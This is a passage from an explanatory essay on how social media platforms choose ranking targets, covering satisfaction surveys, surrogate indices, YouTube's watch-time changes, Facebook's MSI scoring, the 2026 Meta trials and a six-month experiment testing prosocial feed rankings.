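| "To what extent does this video match your interests?" | 58,872 | 78.2% | 73.1% |

The return question cut the model's errors from 22 in every 100 people to 17, while the other two questions made no significant difference. This is partly because people who say whether they will return are forecasting exactly what the researchers wanted to predict. They may also know something that the platform doesn't, such as that they are about to go on holiday or have decided to use the app less. Information like that would improve a forecast but wouldn't help with ranking, because it applies equally to everything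 in the person's feed.

The two questions can rank the same videos in opposite orders. A two-minute video that shows someone how to fix a dripping tap may be well worth their time but give them no reason to come back for another. Someone who watches an episode of a trashy serial that ends on a cliffhanger may feel that it wasted their evening and still expect to watch the next one. A company that keeps whichever question best predicts whether people come back will favour the serial. In Meta's data, people's average answers to the two questions within a type of content had a correlation of 0.63, so the questions usually agree but can still differ in many cases like these.

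Choosing a question this way turns satisfaction into a means of predicting retention, because the company uses only the opinions that predict what people will do. If viewers reliably said that certain videos were a waste of time but came back anyway, the company would not choose the question that recorded their complaint.

Platforms have also chosen survey questions to suit aims they already had. Cunningham and colleagues report that companies test wordings until the answers match their existing measures of quality, and that they can then use an innocuous question to justify a more controversial change. Former Facebook employees have said that the company asked users whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers tracked other measures of misinformation.

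Bakhshi and colleagues, however, make a good case that ranking by people's stated intention to return aligns the user's interests with the platform's, since retention and content quality improved together in their test. Checking answers against later behaviour is also a sensible guard against people who say what sounds good. In the two-self model by Kleinberg and colleagues, return is a better sign of value than time spent. A satisfaction measure that also helps the business is also likely to survive the next change of management, whereas one that loses the company users will always need somebody to defend it.

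The argument is weakest when people return for reasons other than the product's value to them. The experiments on time limits and collective traps found that people may return out of habit or because all their friends are there. Next-day return is especially likely to reflect habit, because a habit can easily last a day after someone stops enjoying the product.

Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that next-day predictions and a 14-day test don't establish longer-term value to users, and that their survey question covers single videos rather than whole sessions. An October 2025 preprint of the paper described engagement signals as inadequate for capturing "long-term user satisfaction and retention". The published version replaced this with a narrower phrase about users returning to the platform, although the subtitle still refers to long-term user value.

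Meta's other project casts doubt on judging a survey question by whether it predicts return. The interest question failed to predict return, but Meta used it for Reels and the resulting model reportedly improved retention. A single answer can be a poor predictor of whether a particular person will return tomorrow, while a feed built from many predicted answers still makes people a little more likely to return. So a question that can't forecast return may still be a good one to rank by, even for a company that cares mainly about retention. The "worth your time" question has been useful for other purposes as well. When Facebook added predicted answers to its ranking of political content in a 15-day test in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12%.

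### Why a flourishing scale doesn't fit

A life-satisfaction question would work for the first two steps of the same procedure but would be a problem at the third. A platform can ask a random sample of users how satisfied they are with their lives and weight the answers. But the model then has to learn which items lead to good answers, and the answers aren't about items.

Suppose someone watches 100 videos a day and answers the life-satisfaction question once a month, and their score falls from 7 to 6. The platform has to identify which of the month's 3,000 videos, if any, contributed to the drop, though the cause may be something else, such as a new boss. Working out which earlier actions caused a later result is called the credit assignment problem.

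Small effects make the problem much harder. Cunningham and colleagues found that even substantial changes to ranking typically move broad measures such as wellbeing by less than 0.05 SD over one to six months. By the usual statistical standards, detecting an effect of 0.05 SD takes about 6,300 people in each of two groups, which is easy for a large platform. But if that effect came equally from 3,000 videos, detecting the contribution of one video would take more than 50 billion people per group. A platform could more easily detect the effects of broad kinds of content, but it would then learn something like "show less of this genre", which is far coarser than the item-by-item predictions that a ranking uses.

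Retention has a milder form of the same problem. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, explain that Pinterest, a site for finding and saving images, can't easily train on retention directly, because return visits are infrequent, come late and depend only a little on any one recommendation. They looked instead for behaviour within a session that predicts whether a barely active user will become a regular one, as about 4% of barely active users did. Clicks and shallow browsing across many topics at first seemed to predict a higher chance of this. After the researchers adjusted for how much each person had been shown, both predicted a lower chance, while saving images and exploring a topic in depth still predicted a higher one. Pinterest then rewarded the deeper behaviour in its ranking, and engagement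 and retention rose in live tests.

A company could look for early signs of flourishing in the same way, but it would have much less data. Pinterest automatically records whether every user comes back. Life satisfaction isn't recorded automatically, so each data point requires a person to answer a question, then answer it again months later. Stray and colleagues call long-term wellbeing a major open problem for recommenders, partly because the systems would have to optimise for outcomes that take months or years to appear.

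### Predicting the long run from the short run

Economists and statisticians use a surrogate index to predict a long-run outcome from signals that are available early. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, credit its modern form to Athey and colleagues. They give the typical example of using a week of clicks, comments and return visits to predict how a ranking change will affect daily active users after six months. They suggest that chatbot developers may face a similar problem when they adjust a model or its standing instructions.

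To apply the method to flourishing, a company would:

1. Collect past data on people's early signals, such as how they rated their sessions, and on their life satisfaction a year later.
2. Fit a model that predicts the later score from the early signals.
3. Run a short experiment with a new ranking, and calculate the predicted score for everyone in both groups.
4. Take the difference between the groups' average predictions as the estimated long-run effect.

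Suppose that in past data, a one-point difference in people's session ratings goes with a 0.5-point difference in their life satisfaction a year later. If a new ranking raises session ratings by 0.2 points, the index predicts that life satisfaction a year later will be 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 points higher. The company gets this prediction within two weeks.

The method depends mainly on an assumption called surrogacy. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) defines it this way: once you know someone's prior characteristics and early signals, knowing which version they received doesn't help you predict the long-run outcome any better. Usually this means that the change affects the long-run outcome only through the signals the company measured. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) applies the assumption to a subscription business, where a discount would have to affect later retention only through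 short-term measures such as how much people read and spend.

Suppose the new ranking in the example also keeps people up later. Over a year, the lost sleep lowers their life satisfaction by 0.3 points but doesn't affect how they rate their sessions. The true effect is then 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2, so a company following the index would adopt a change that makes people worse off. Statisticians call this reversal the surrogate paradox. The company can make surrogacy more plausible by adding signals such as the time of night, but it has to think of them first.

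A permanent change to a feed almost certainly violates surrogacy to some degree. Surrogacy is the assumption that a change affects the long-term outcome only through what the short-term measurements capture, but a permanent change keeps affecting people after those measurements stop. Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Many Hands Make Light Work*, found evidence against surrogacy in 196 experiments at DoorDash, a delivery company. Recommenders complicate matters further because they keep learning from their users. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment on a digital wellbeing campaign in which the recommender seems to have learned from people's reactions and reversed the campaign's intended effect. A company that measured only the first few days could have missed the reversal.

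The index can also fail even when the early signals capture every effect of the change. Perhaps people with close friends enjoy their sessions more and have more satisfying lives. The link between ratings and life satisfaction would then mostly reflect friendship. If raising someone's session rating by a point really adds only 0.1 to their life satisfaction, the gain in the example is 0.02 and the index overstates it fivefold. Sigerson and colleagues report that many participants in an industry workshop doubted that a media platform could ever remove this sort of bias from ordinary usage data.

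A second assumption, comparability, is that the past relationship still holds in the new experiment. It may not if the data come from a feed of friends' photos and the new feed shows videos by strangers. It can also fail because people start trying to raise the signal itself. One workshop participant described a team that finds a link between activity on day 7 and activity on day 60, then sends everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 rises, but it no longer predicts activity on day 60 as it did before.

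Even so, short experiments usually predict the direction of longer-term business outcomes. Across 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of cases. The exceptions tend to be changes to content quality, the changes someone concerned with flourishing would be most likely to make. When Microsoft deliberately gave some Bing users worse search results, those users put more effort into searching at first but gradually came back less often. Nobody has a comparable record for wellbeing, so the Netflix result gives little reason to trust short experiments to predict it.

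Hartog and colleagues propose learning from past experiments instead of past users. They examine how effects in the first 20 days related to effects on day 55 in earlier experiments, then apply the pattern from the most similar ones to a new case. This avoids much of the bias, but it requires many completed long experiments. Sigerson and colleagues say that many organisations have too few to do this even for business outcomes. Using the method for flourishing would require many experiments that had also tracked how people's lives went.

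Checking an index takes far fewer long experiments than building one. A platform could rank by answers about items, judge its product changes partly by answers about whole sessions, and survey a few groups about their lives over six months or a year to check whether relying on the other two was a mistake. One platform at the earlier workshop recommended session surveys for roughly this reason, as a middle step between asking people about a video and asking about their lives. The life-satisfaction answers would stay out of the ranking score. The company would use them to decide whether to keep a major change, and 6,300 people per group may well be enough for that.

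## What happened when platforms changed their targets?

Platforms have already made several changes big enough to deserve that kind of long check. YouTube moved from clicks to watch time in 2012 and later gave more weight to satisfaction. In 2018, Facebook began prioritizing what it called "meaningful social interactions". Both companies said users would benefit, and both accepted an immediate fall in a metric their staff had been trying to raise. Leaks and lawsuits have since exposed much of what Facebook's staff found, but most of the evidence on YouTube comes from the company itself.

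### YouTube's move from clicks to watch time

Until 2012, YouTube recommended videos according to how many clicks they received. *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012), YouTube's announcement of the change, compares this to suggesting a television show because many people had briefly flipped to it while channel surfing. In a later account, YouTube describes a tennis fan who clicks on what looks like footage of a Wimbledon match and finds somebody in a bedroom talking about it. The fan might open several such videos before finding the match, and each would be credited with a click.

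The new target was watch time, the number of minutes people spend viewing. YouTube said this would make viewing more enjoyable, but it also wanted to grow. In another 2012 post, YouTube compared the 4 billion hours a month people spent on the site with the several hours a day an average household watched television, and concluded that "we've got a lot of growing to do".

Views immediately fell by about 20%. Cristos Goodrow, an engineering executive who worked on the recommendations, told Businessworld that the drop was scary because the whole company had been working to increase views. Watch time then rose more than it had after all but one other change, and most videos with misleading titles and thumbnails began to disappear. Cunningham and colleagues add that retention increased in the long run.

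*YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'* (Bergen and Shaw, 2019) reports that critics inside and outside the company said watch time rewarded outlandish and offensive videos. YouTube also came to accept that people can regret time they chose to spend, and its account gives the example of someone who stays up late watching random videos when they could have been learning a language.

### From watch time to satisfaction

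YouTube's answer was "valued watchtime", which counts only the time people spend on videos they rate four or five stars out of five. If someone watches a 20-minute tutorial and gives it five stars, then watches 30 minutes of clips and gives them three stars, the watch time is 50 minutes and the valued watchtime is 20. Few people rate any given video, so YouTube predicts the missing ratings, much as described earlier.

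Jim McFadden, a YouTube engineer, traced the idea to watching a commencement speech by the novelist David Foster Wallace. He thought the speech was really good, but YouTube's data didn't record how much he liked it. McFadden also worried that too many people felt their nightly hours of sports highlights and comedy clips were a waste, according to a 2017 report carried by Arab News.

It is unclear exactly when YouTube changed its target. A spokeswoman told Bergen and Shaw that the company altered its recommendation system in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", but the 2017 report dates the use of survey answers to January of that year. By then YouTube was surveying nearly 10% of its users, with answers ranging from "one of the best" to "one of the worst", but its chief goal was still to maximise viewing time. YouTube seems to have added satisfaction as a target without replacing watch time. In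 2019 it was also using an internal measure called "quality watch time", and people familiar with its plans said the company had not settled how the measure worked.

In its account, YouTube gives no figure for how much satisfaction rose. The best evidence that pleasing people needn't reduce viewing time comes from a narrower change in 2015, when YouTube began to demote sensational, tabloid-style videos. Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but after about two and a half months it was 0.5% higher than it would have been without the demotion.

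Satisfaction had a different weakness, which YouTube's engineers saw early. A viewer who loves a video claiming that the moon landing was a hoax will rate it highly, and the system will then recommend more like it. "People will report satisfaction on quite a variety of things," Goodrow said in 2017. Becca Lewis, a researcher at Stanford, gave Bergen and Shaw the example of Red Ice TV, a channel that critics accused of promoting white supremacy. Its five most recent videos had more than 30 times as many likes as dislikes. Ratings can also be misleadingly low, because groups of users sometimes organise to rate a video badly.

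YouTube therefore overrides satisfaction on some subjects. Human evaluators judge whether videos are authoritative or "borderline" (close to breaking the rules, or spreading harmful misinformation), and a model extends their judgements to the rest of the site. After YouTube began demoting borderline videos in 2019, Americans spent 70% less time watching recommended borderline videos from channels they didn't subscribe to.

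A defender of satisfaction can reasonably reply that star ratings were never meant to measure truth. YouTube also reports that only a very small share of its viewers find borderline videos satisfying, so the two aims conflict for only a few people. But those people get what they asked for less often because evaluators judged it bad for them or for others.

YouTube describes its current aim in similar terms. Its page *Recommendations*, online in 2026, gives the goal as "relevant and satisfying viewing experiences" and says the system also considers a channel's reputation and quality. The page doesn't give the weight of each.

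### Facebook's turn to meaningful social interactions

Before 2018, Facebook ranked posts by how likely people were to comment on them, like them or show interest in other ways. In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that product teams' goal would change from helping people find relevant content to helping them have "more meaningful social interactions" (Fortune, 2018). Adam Mosseri, then head of the News Feed, explained that Facebook would predict which posts would start conversations and rank them higher (Mosseri, 2018, *Bringing People Closer Together*).

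Zuckerberg's stated reason was wellbeing, and he cited research that using social media to connect with people we care about can make us feel less lonely, which correlates with long-term happiness and health. He said passively reading articles or watching videos "may not be as good" (NPR, 2018). He also warned that people would probably spend less time on Facebook.

Facebook had another reason, which it did not publicize. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, used leaked internal documents to show that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017. People were also writing fewer original posts, and staff feared that users might eventually leave. The decline was partly visible from outside. An analyst quoted in a second report by Fortune (2018) had found a small fall in Facebook use in Nielsen's audience data. An employee in an internal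 training video combined both reasons, saying, "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them."

At the end of January, Facebook (2018) reported that it had cut the time people spent on the site by about 50 million hours a day. That was roughly 5% of the total, or a little over two minutes per daily user, according to SiliconANGLE's *Facebook tops earnings forecasts, but will site changes slow growth?* (2018). The cut is often presented as a result of the new target, but it came from changes in the last quarter of 2017, such as showing fewer viral videos. These preceded the changes to the feed that Zuckerberg had just announced, according to Reuters' *Facebook forecasts rising ad sales despite dip in usage*. The cut was still a sacrifice, at least in the short run, and Facebook's shares fell about 4% after Zuckerberg reported it.

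### How wellbeing became a count of comments

To put the new goal into practice, Facebook needed a number. It gave each kind of interaction a score and added the scores up into a measure it called MSI:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Multipliers then raised or lowered the points depending on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Before multipliers, a photo of a new baby with 200 likes and four significant comments earns 200 + 4 × 30 = 320 points. A provocative post with 20 likes and 40 significant comments earns 20 + 40 × 30 = 1,220, almost four times as much, even if most of the commenters are attacking it.

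Zuckerberg's aim went through several substitutions on the way to this measure:

1. Research linked wellbeing with contact between people who care about each other.
2. Facebook treated interaction on the site as a sign of such contact.
3. It counted interactions by type, mostly without regard to whether they were friendly.
4. Its teams then worked to raise the count.

Each of the first three steps has some merit. A comment takes more effort than a like, and people comment on their friends' posts. But the research was about a kind of relationship, and arguments between strangers also produce comments. By the fourth step, Facebook's target was still made of engagement, with different weights.

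Stray and colleagues call the usual way of building a value into a recommender "values engineering". Designers identify a concept such as clickbait, find a way to measure it, and adjust the ranking to produce more or less of it. The measure is usually a model trained on examples that people have labelled. Facebook followed the same steps, but its measure was a points table rather than a model of what people found meaningful. Stray and colleagues observe that models trained on people's labels catch clickbait better than hand-designed measures do. They also criticise values engineering for tackling one problem at a time, often after it has become widespread, and note that fixing one problem can cause another. Their example is the move from clicks to time spent, which may reduce clickbait but increase addiction. Another objection is that designers tend to notice the problems that affect people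 like themselves.

### What Facebook's documents showed

The change worked as a business decision. Hagey and Horwitz report that in tests in August 2018, people spent less time on Facebook, as predicted, but the fall in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. Users also found posts from people close to them more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances.

In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people, comparing users who had the new ranking with a group that had gone six months without it. According to Cunningham and colleagues, it found no difference in general wellbeing, though the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5%. If the two groups were the same size, a survey that large would usually detect a difference of about 0.02 standard deviations, so any average effect on the wellbeing of people seeing the new feed was probably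 tiny. In other surveys that summer, many users said the quality of their feeds had gone down.

However, a comparison like this can understate the harm from a new ranking, because both groups saw posts by the same publishers, politicians and friends. If the ranking led those people to write angrier posts, both groups would see some of them, and comparing the groups would miss the effect of that shared exposure.

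Publishers said this was happening. In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, complained to Facebook about the success of a BuzzFeed post, "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. At 30 points each, the shares and comments would be worth up to 870,000 points before multipliers. BuzzFeed's news videos and its articles on self-care and animals did much worse, and Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

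One Polish party's social media team also told Facebook's researchers that, by its estimate, the change had shifted its posts from an even split of positive and negative to 80% negative. Parties in Spain said they had learnt that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Facebook's data scientists concluded that the heavy weight on reshares was giving angry voices more reach.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Publishers had reason to complain because they had lost traffic; BuzzFeed's fell by 13% in the first half of 2018. The Polish figure is the party's own estimate. Facebook's spokesman pointed out that partisan divisions in America had been growing for decades before the platform existed. The company's tests are more convincing, because Facebook changed the ranking and observed the effects. For posts about politics and health, it reduced the weight given to the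 comments and shares it predicted further down a chain of reshares, and less false content spread.

Facebook adopted that fix for politics and health in the spring of 2020, and staff then proposed extending it to everything. According to a memo by Anna Stepanov, who led the team, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Facebook had introduced MSI for people's wellbeing, but a material drop in it would now be enough to reject a change meant to protect them. In a leaked, undated plan for testing limits on reshares, Facebook staff listed MSI and sessions (how often people open the app) together as "core growth metrics".

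*Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merril and Oremus, 2021) reported that from 2017 Facebook gave every emoji reaction, including the angry face, five times the weight of a like. The Cato Institute objected that people used "love" about 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so the extra weight mostly promoted posts that people loved. This is a fair point about the average post, but posts that drew many angry reactions were more likely to contain misinformation or abuse, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*. Facebook eventually cut the weight of the angry face to zero.

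Even deliberate demotions could fail. Facebook sometimes halved the score of a post it judged to be bad, but Nieman Lab (2021) reports that a few posts had scores as high as a billion, so halving could still leave one at the top of a feed.

In 2021 Facebook partly abandoned the target when it stopped counting predicted comments and shares in its ranking of political posts. Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025), in *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, studied more than 5 million posts from 40 news organisations and found that the platform had made news less visible over those years.

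### Two experiments and the length of a test

In 2020 Facebook asked users whether posts they had seen were good or bad for the world. Users were more likely to call a post bad if it had reached many people. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) describes how a team trained a model to predict these answers and demoted the posts it picked out. Users saw fewer objectionable posts, but they also opened Facebook less often. "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions," the team wrote. It then tried a weaker demotion on a larger set of posts. This left more objectionable posts in the feed than the first version had, but it didn't reduce sessions or time spent, and Facebook approved it.

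In a separate Facebook experiment that ran for more than a year, the company sent some users only the notifications it judged relevant to them. Sigerson and colleagues report that these users spent less time on Facebook than the control group at first, but more after a year. Perhaps people pay more attention to notifications when most of them are worth opening. If Facebook had stopped the experiment after a few weeks, it would have concluded that the extra notifications were good for business.

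The same reversal appears in several other cases:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube demotes tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time above the comparison group's after three months |
| Facebook sends fewer notifications | Time spent falls | Time spent above the control group's after a year |
| Facebook removes some quality measures from the ranking for a test group | Posts viewed up about 0.4% after one month | Overall activity lower after two years |

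Roose and colleagues give no long-run result for the stronger "bad for the world" demotion, so nobody outside Facebook can tell whether the company gave up a lasting gain or avoided a lasting loss. The demotion might also have benefited Facebook if the company had waited, since changes to content quality are among the usual exceptions to the rule that short tests get the direction right. But Sigerson and colleagues add that published work exaggerates how often such reversals happen, because they make interesting reading.

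The drop in sessions is also ambiguous. People who call a post "bad for the world" are judging its effect on others, and they can still enjoy it. If they did, the demotion meant that users saw fewer posts they liked, and they came back less often because they were less satisfied. In that case, a company that aimed only at satisfaction would have had no reason to make the change.

### Two slogans about time

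Companies have also announced targets without first defining how to measure them. Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, popularised the phrase "time well spent" in a campaign against products designed to capture people's attention. By January 2018 Zuckerberg was using it, saying that Facebook wanted to make sure "the time we all spend on Facebook is time well spent", as Time (2018) reported. YouTube also uses the phrase in its account of its recommendations, arguing that for the vast majority of people, borderline content doesn't meet "that bar of time ...".

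Companies adopted "time well spent", the phrase Harris had used to criticise them, to describe their own plans. This was a partial success for the campaign, because Facebook did cut back on viral video. But the phrase doesn't specify who judges whether the time was well spent. YouTube bases valued watchtime on viewers' ratings of the videos, while Facebook's MSI treats a comment as evidence that the time was worthwhile, without asking the person who wrote it.

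Elon Musk, who bought Twitter in 2022 and renamed it X, has said that the platform should maximise "unregretted user-seconds". This seems a better target than time spent, because it excludes time that people regret. To measure it, X would have to ask people what they regretted, or use survey responses to predict what they would say, as YouTube does. X has published no such measure. Its ranking code counts some negative actions, such as tapping "not interested", but people can regret an hour of scrolling without tapping anything.

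### What the trials revealed about time goals

In 2026, American courts heard evidence about whether Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had stopped trying to increase the time people spent on its platforms. The first trial, in Los Angeles, concerned a 20-year-old woman who said that using Instagram and YouTube as a child had harmed her mental health. Zuckerberg had told Congress that Instagram's staff had no goals to increase time spent on the app. *Zuckerberg on whether addictive things get used more* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that he told the court Meta used to have such goals but deliberately moved away from them to focus on usefulness.

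In emails from 2014 and 2015, Zuckerberg set goals of raising time spent by double-digit percentages, according to *Zuckerberg Testifies in Youth Screen Addiction Trial*. Michigan Public's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026) reports that other documents described goals for increasing the time 10-year-olds spent on Instagram, whose minimum age is 13.

It is less clear whether the goals ended. According to California Insider's *Meta Chief Zuckerberg Testifies in High-Stakes Social Media Addiction Trial*, most of the documents about time spent dated from 2017 or 2018, which fits Zuckerberg's account. But a 2022 document listed "milestones" for average daily use of Instagram to grow from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 in 2026. Mosseri, by then the head of Instagram, had also written that his "stretch goal" was to get on track to pass TikTok in time spent.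 The Daily Journal reports that Zuckerberg disputed the lawyer's reading of the milestones. According to KQ2, he told the court that time spent was a way of measuring Instagram against its competitors.

A company can track time spent without telling anyone to increase it, so both accounts could be true. In practice, the difference between tracking it and telling staff to increase it may be small. If managers expect the number to rise by 15% in three years and compare it with a rival's, their staff will probably notice which projects raise it.

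Instagram has a reminder to take a break, which users have to switch on. In a second trial, in Oakland, a former Meta data scientist told the jury that the company had rejected a proposal to turn it on by default because of the effect on core metrics, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in*. Defaults can greatly affect how many people use such a feature. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, quoted in a separate lawsuit, 0.72% of people hid the like counts on posts when they had to choose the setting, while 35% left them hidden when that was the default.

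Meta settled the case before the jury could weigh this testimony. On 26 August 2026, it agreed to pay $17 billion and add child-safety measures to resolve the claims of 47 states, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). The Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17B settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reports that the deal ended the trial before Zuckerberg's expected testimony.

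Meta now describes its aim for Instagram as "utility and value". It has also added predictions of users' survey answers to some of its rankings, as with the interest model for Facebook Reels, although those rankings still depend mostly on users' behaviour.

### Do satisfied users stay?

Critics say platforms sell attention to advertisers, so they will adopt a target that is better for users only when it also increases use. The companies reply that their interests and their users' interests coincide in the long run, because people leave products that are bad for them. Mosseri told the Los Angeles court that it was "not good for the company, over the long run" to profit from decisions that were poor for people's wellbeing.

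The companies' case is better than critics often allow. YouTube gave up a fifth of its views, and Facebook gave up 50 million hours of use a day. Facebook also passed up extra revenue. In February 2018, a researcher almost entirely switched off feed ranking for 0.05% of users. Those users engaged less and hid 50% more posts, but Facebook earned more from advertising as they scrolled, according to Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021). A company that cared only about short-term revenue would have been interested in switching off ranking for everyone.

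A company that cared mainly about keeping its users would also make these sacrifices. YouTube's viewers eventually watched more, and Facebook was already worried about people leaving. Cunningham and colleagues found that several platforms had at least one survey model whose predictions correlated with long-term retention, but other survey questions showed no such link. So users who are satisfied by some measures do tend to stay, and a company can choose which measure to use.

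Zuckerberg told the court that his "basic assumption" was that "if something is valuable, people will use it more". This is plausible, but a company that judges its products by use also needs the reverse to be true, that if people use something more, it must be valuable. When the plaintiff's lawyer, Mark Lanier, asked whether people also tend to use something more if it is addictive, Zuckerberg replied, "I'm not sure what to say to that." He had described part of the problem in 2018, when he wrote that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking the rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". Greater use could still be a sign of value for a whole product over several years, since people may tire of a feed full of such posts. But the experiments on time limits and on students who wished their platform didn't exist suggest that many people stay anyway.

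The two explanations are easiest to tell apart when a change seemed good for users but likely to reduce use. Facebook weakened the "bad for the world" demotion when sessions fell, Zuckerberg made the wider limit on reshares depend on its effect on MSI, and, if the testimony in Oakland is right, Meta kept the break reminder off by default to protect its metrics. Facebook's spokesman said in 2020 that the company never made a change to the News Feed solely because of its effect on time spent, and other considerations may well have played a part. Even so, the pattern fits the critics' explanation better. Both companies were willing to give up clicks, views and minutes, but in these cases neither knowingly accepted a lasting fall in how often people came back.

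Retention figures miss some of the people a platform has served best. Someone who uses YouTube every evening for three months to learn Spanish, and then spends those evenings talking to Spanish friends, has got what they came for. Even if they gave every lesson five stars, they would look the same in those figures as someone who left because the videos were bad.

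## Do feeds redesigned for people's good make them better off?

Facebook and YouTube chose which changes to test, and outsiders learned the results mostly from leaks and company announcements. Researchers can now test new feeds without a platform's permission by asking volunteers to install a browser extension, a small program that can reorder the platform's usual feed, remove posts or add new ones before the page appears on the screen.

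*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used this method to test five alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit at once. The researchers randomly assigned 9,386 American adults to one of the five or to a control group that kept the normal feeds. The six-month experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025, spanning the presidential election. Three of the rankings came from a competition judged by academics, and the researchers chose the other two.

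Four of the rankings were designed to reduce affective polarization, the tendency to feel much warmer towards supporters of one's own party than towards the other side's. The fifth was designed to improve people's knowledge of the news. The organisers had also invited entries aimed at wellbeing, according to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *Dependent Variables*, but wellbeing was not a main aim of any of the five. So the experiment mostly tests whether a feed designed to be good for society is also good for the person reading it.

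### How the five rankings worked

The extension sent the text of roughly the first 50 posts on a page to the researchers' server, which had half a second to return a new version. Adverts and uncaptioned photos and videos stayed where they were. The server also handled the control group's posts but returned them in their original order, so every group waited equally long.

*Uprank Bridging* used Perspective, a set of text classifiers from Google's Jigsaw unit, to score each post and comment for reasoning, personal stories, compassion, respect, curiosity and affinity (pointing to something people share). It then put the items with the highest average scores first, which moved posts by about 15 places in a list of 50.

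*Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* took the same average and subtracted two penalties:

score = bridging − ½ × divisive rhetoric − ½ × toxicity

Divisive rhetoric here covers fearmongering, stereotyping, and a blend of scapegoating, moral outrage and alienation (treating opponents as inferior or as outsiders). Toxicity covers rudeness, insults, threats and attacks on someone's identity. Suppose a moving but furious post about a hospital closure scores 0.6 for bridging and 0.4 each for divisive rhetoric and toxicity, which are subtracted at half weight. Its total is 0.6 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.2, so it ranks below a mild post that scores 0.3 for bridging and zero for the other two. *Uprank Bridging* would put the furious post first.

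*Challenging Stereotypes* replaced the most political fifth of a feed with posts that contradict expectations about each party. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o chose these posts from several hundred sources, guided by examples such as Texas producing more solar energy than California. The theory was that people dislike their political opponents partly because they overestimate how extreme those opponents are.

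*Diverse Approval* replaced posts about political and social issues with ones that both parties would supposedly appreciate. The researchers used a smaller OpenAI model to predict, on a scale from 1 to 5, how valuable, interesting and engaging the average Republican and the average Democrat would find each post, and a post needed at least 3 for both. No Republicans or Democrats rated the posts, and the researchers didn't systematically check the model's predictions.

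*Add News* inserted posts from 95 news outlets with high reliability ratings, without removing any other posts. The added posts matched topics the person already saw and made up no more than 15% of their daily posts. Half came from moderate outlets, a quarter from the left and a quarter from the right.

### What changed, and what didn't

The table gives the effects in standard deviations. Asterisks mark results that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

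| Ranking | Polarization | Experience on the platforms | Wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.006 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | +0.003 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | +0.013 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.013 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.016 |
| All five together | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.003 |

The new feeds slightly reduced polarization. People rated their feelings towards each party's voters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), and the average gap between the two ratings was about 40 degrees. The new feeds narrowed this gap by 1.5 degrees, which would reverse roughly two and a half years of growth in American polarization, at about 0.6 degrees a year. However, people became cooler towards their own side as well as warmer towards the other, and neither shift was statistically significant by itself.

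An earlier experiment makes the fall more credible. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used a language model to move posts expressing partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes up or down the X feeds of 1,256 people. After ten days, the gap had changed by 2.1 degrees. The much longer experiment found a similar effect, which suggests that the change doesn't wear off within a few weeks, although neither result shows what would happen over years.

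Time on X rose by 0.32 minutes a day (about 11%), while time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes (about 7%) and time on Reddit by 0.20 minutes (about 11%). The changes in minutes look small because they are averages over everyone's desktop use, including people who never opened a given site. The rise on X suggests that a platform's usual ranking doesn't always maximize how much people use it. It also fits the Twitter audit, in which people said they didn't want many of the political tweets that engagement ranking chose. *Diverse Approval* was an exception, cutting time on X by half a minute a day.

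To measure experience, the researchers asked people whether they had made a meaningful connection or learned something useful on each platform in the past two weeks. They also asked whether people had come across anything there that affected them negatively or that they considered bad for the world. The answers got slightly worse. The statistical evidence for this decline is stronger than for the fall in polarization. The experiment had ten main outcomes, and ten independent tests would have about a 40% chance of producing at least one false positive at the usual threshold. Under a strict correction for this, the fall in experience would still be significant, but the fall in polarization would not.

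*Add News* and *Challenging Stereotypes* account for most of the decline. Stray and colleagues suggest that news can be upsetting, that people may dislike having their preconceptions contradicted, and that posts from strangers may have displaced ones people valued. Displacement can't be the whole explanation, because *Diverse Approval* also swapped in posts from strangers and barely affected people's experience. *The Hidden Toll of Social Media News* (2026) links news exposure on social media with more depression, stress and anxiety, but also with less loneliness, so extra news could have mixed effects on people's lives.

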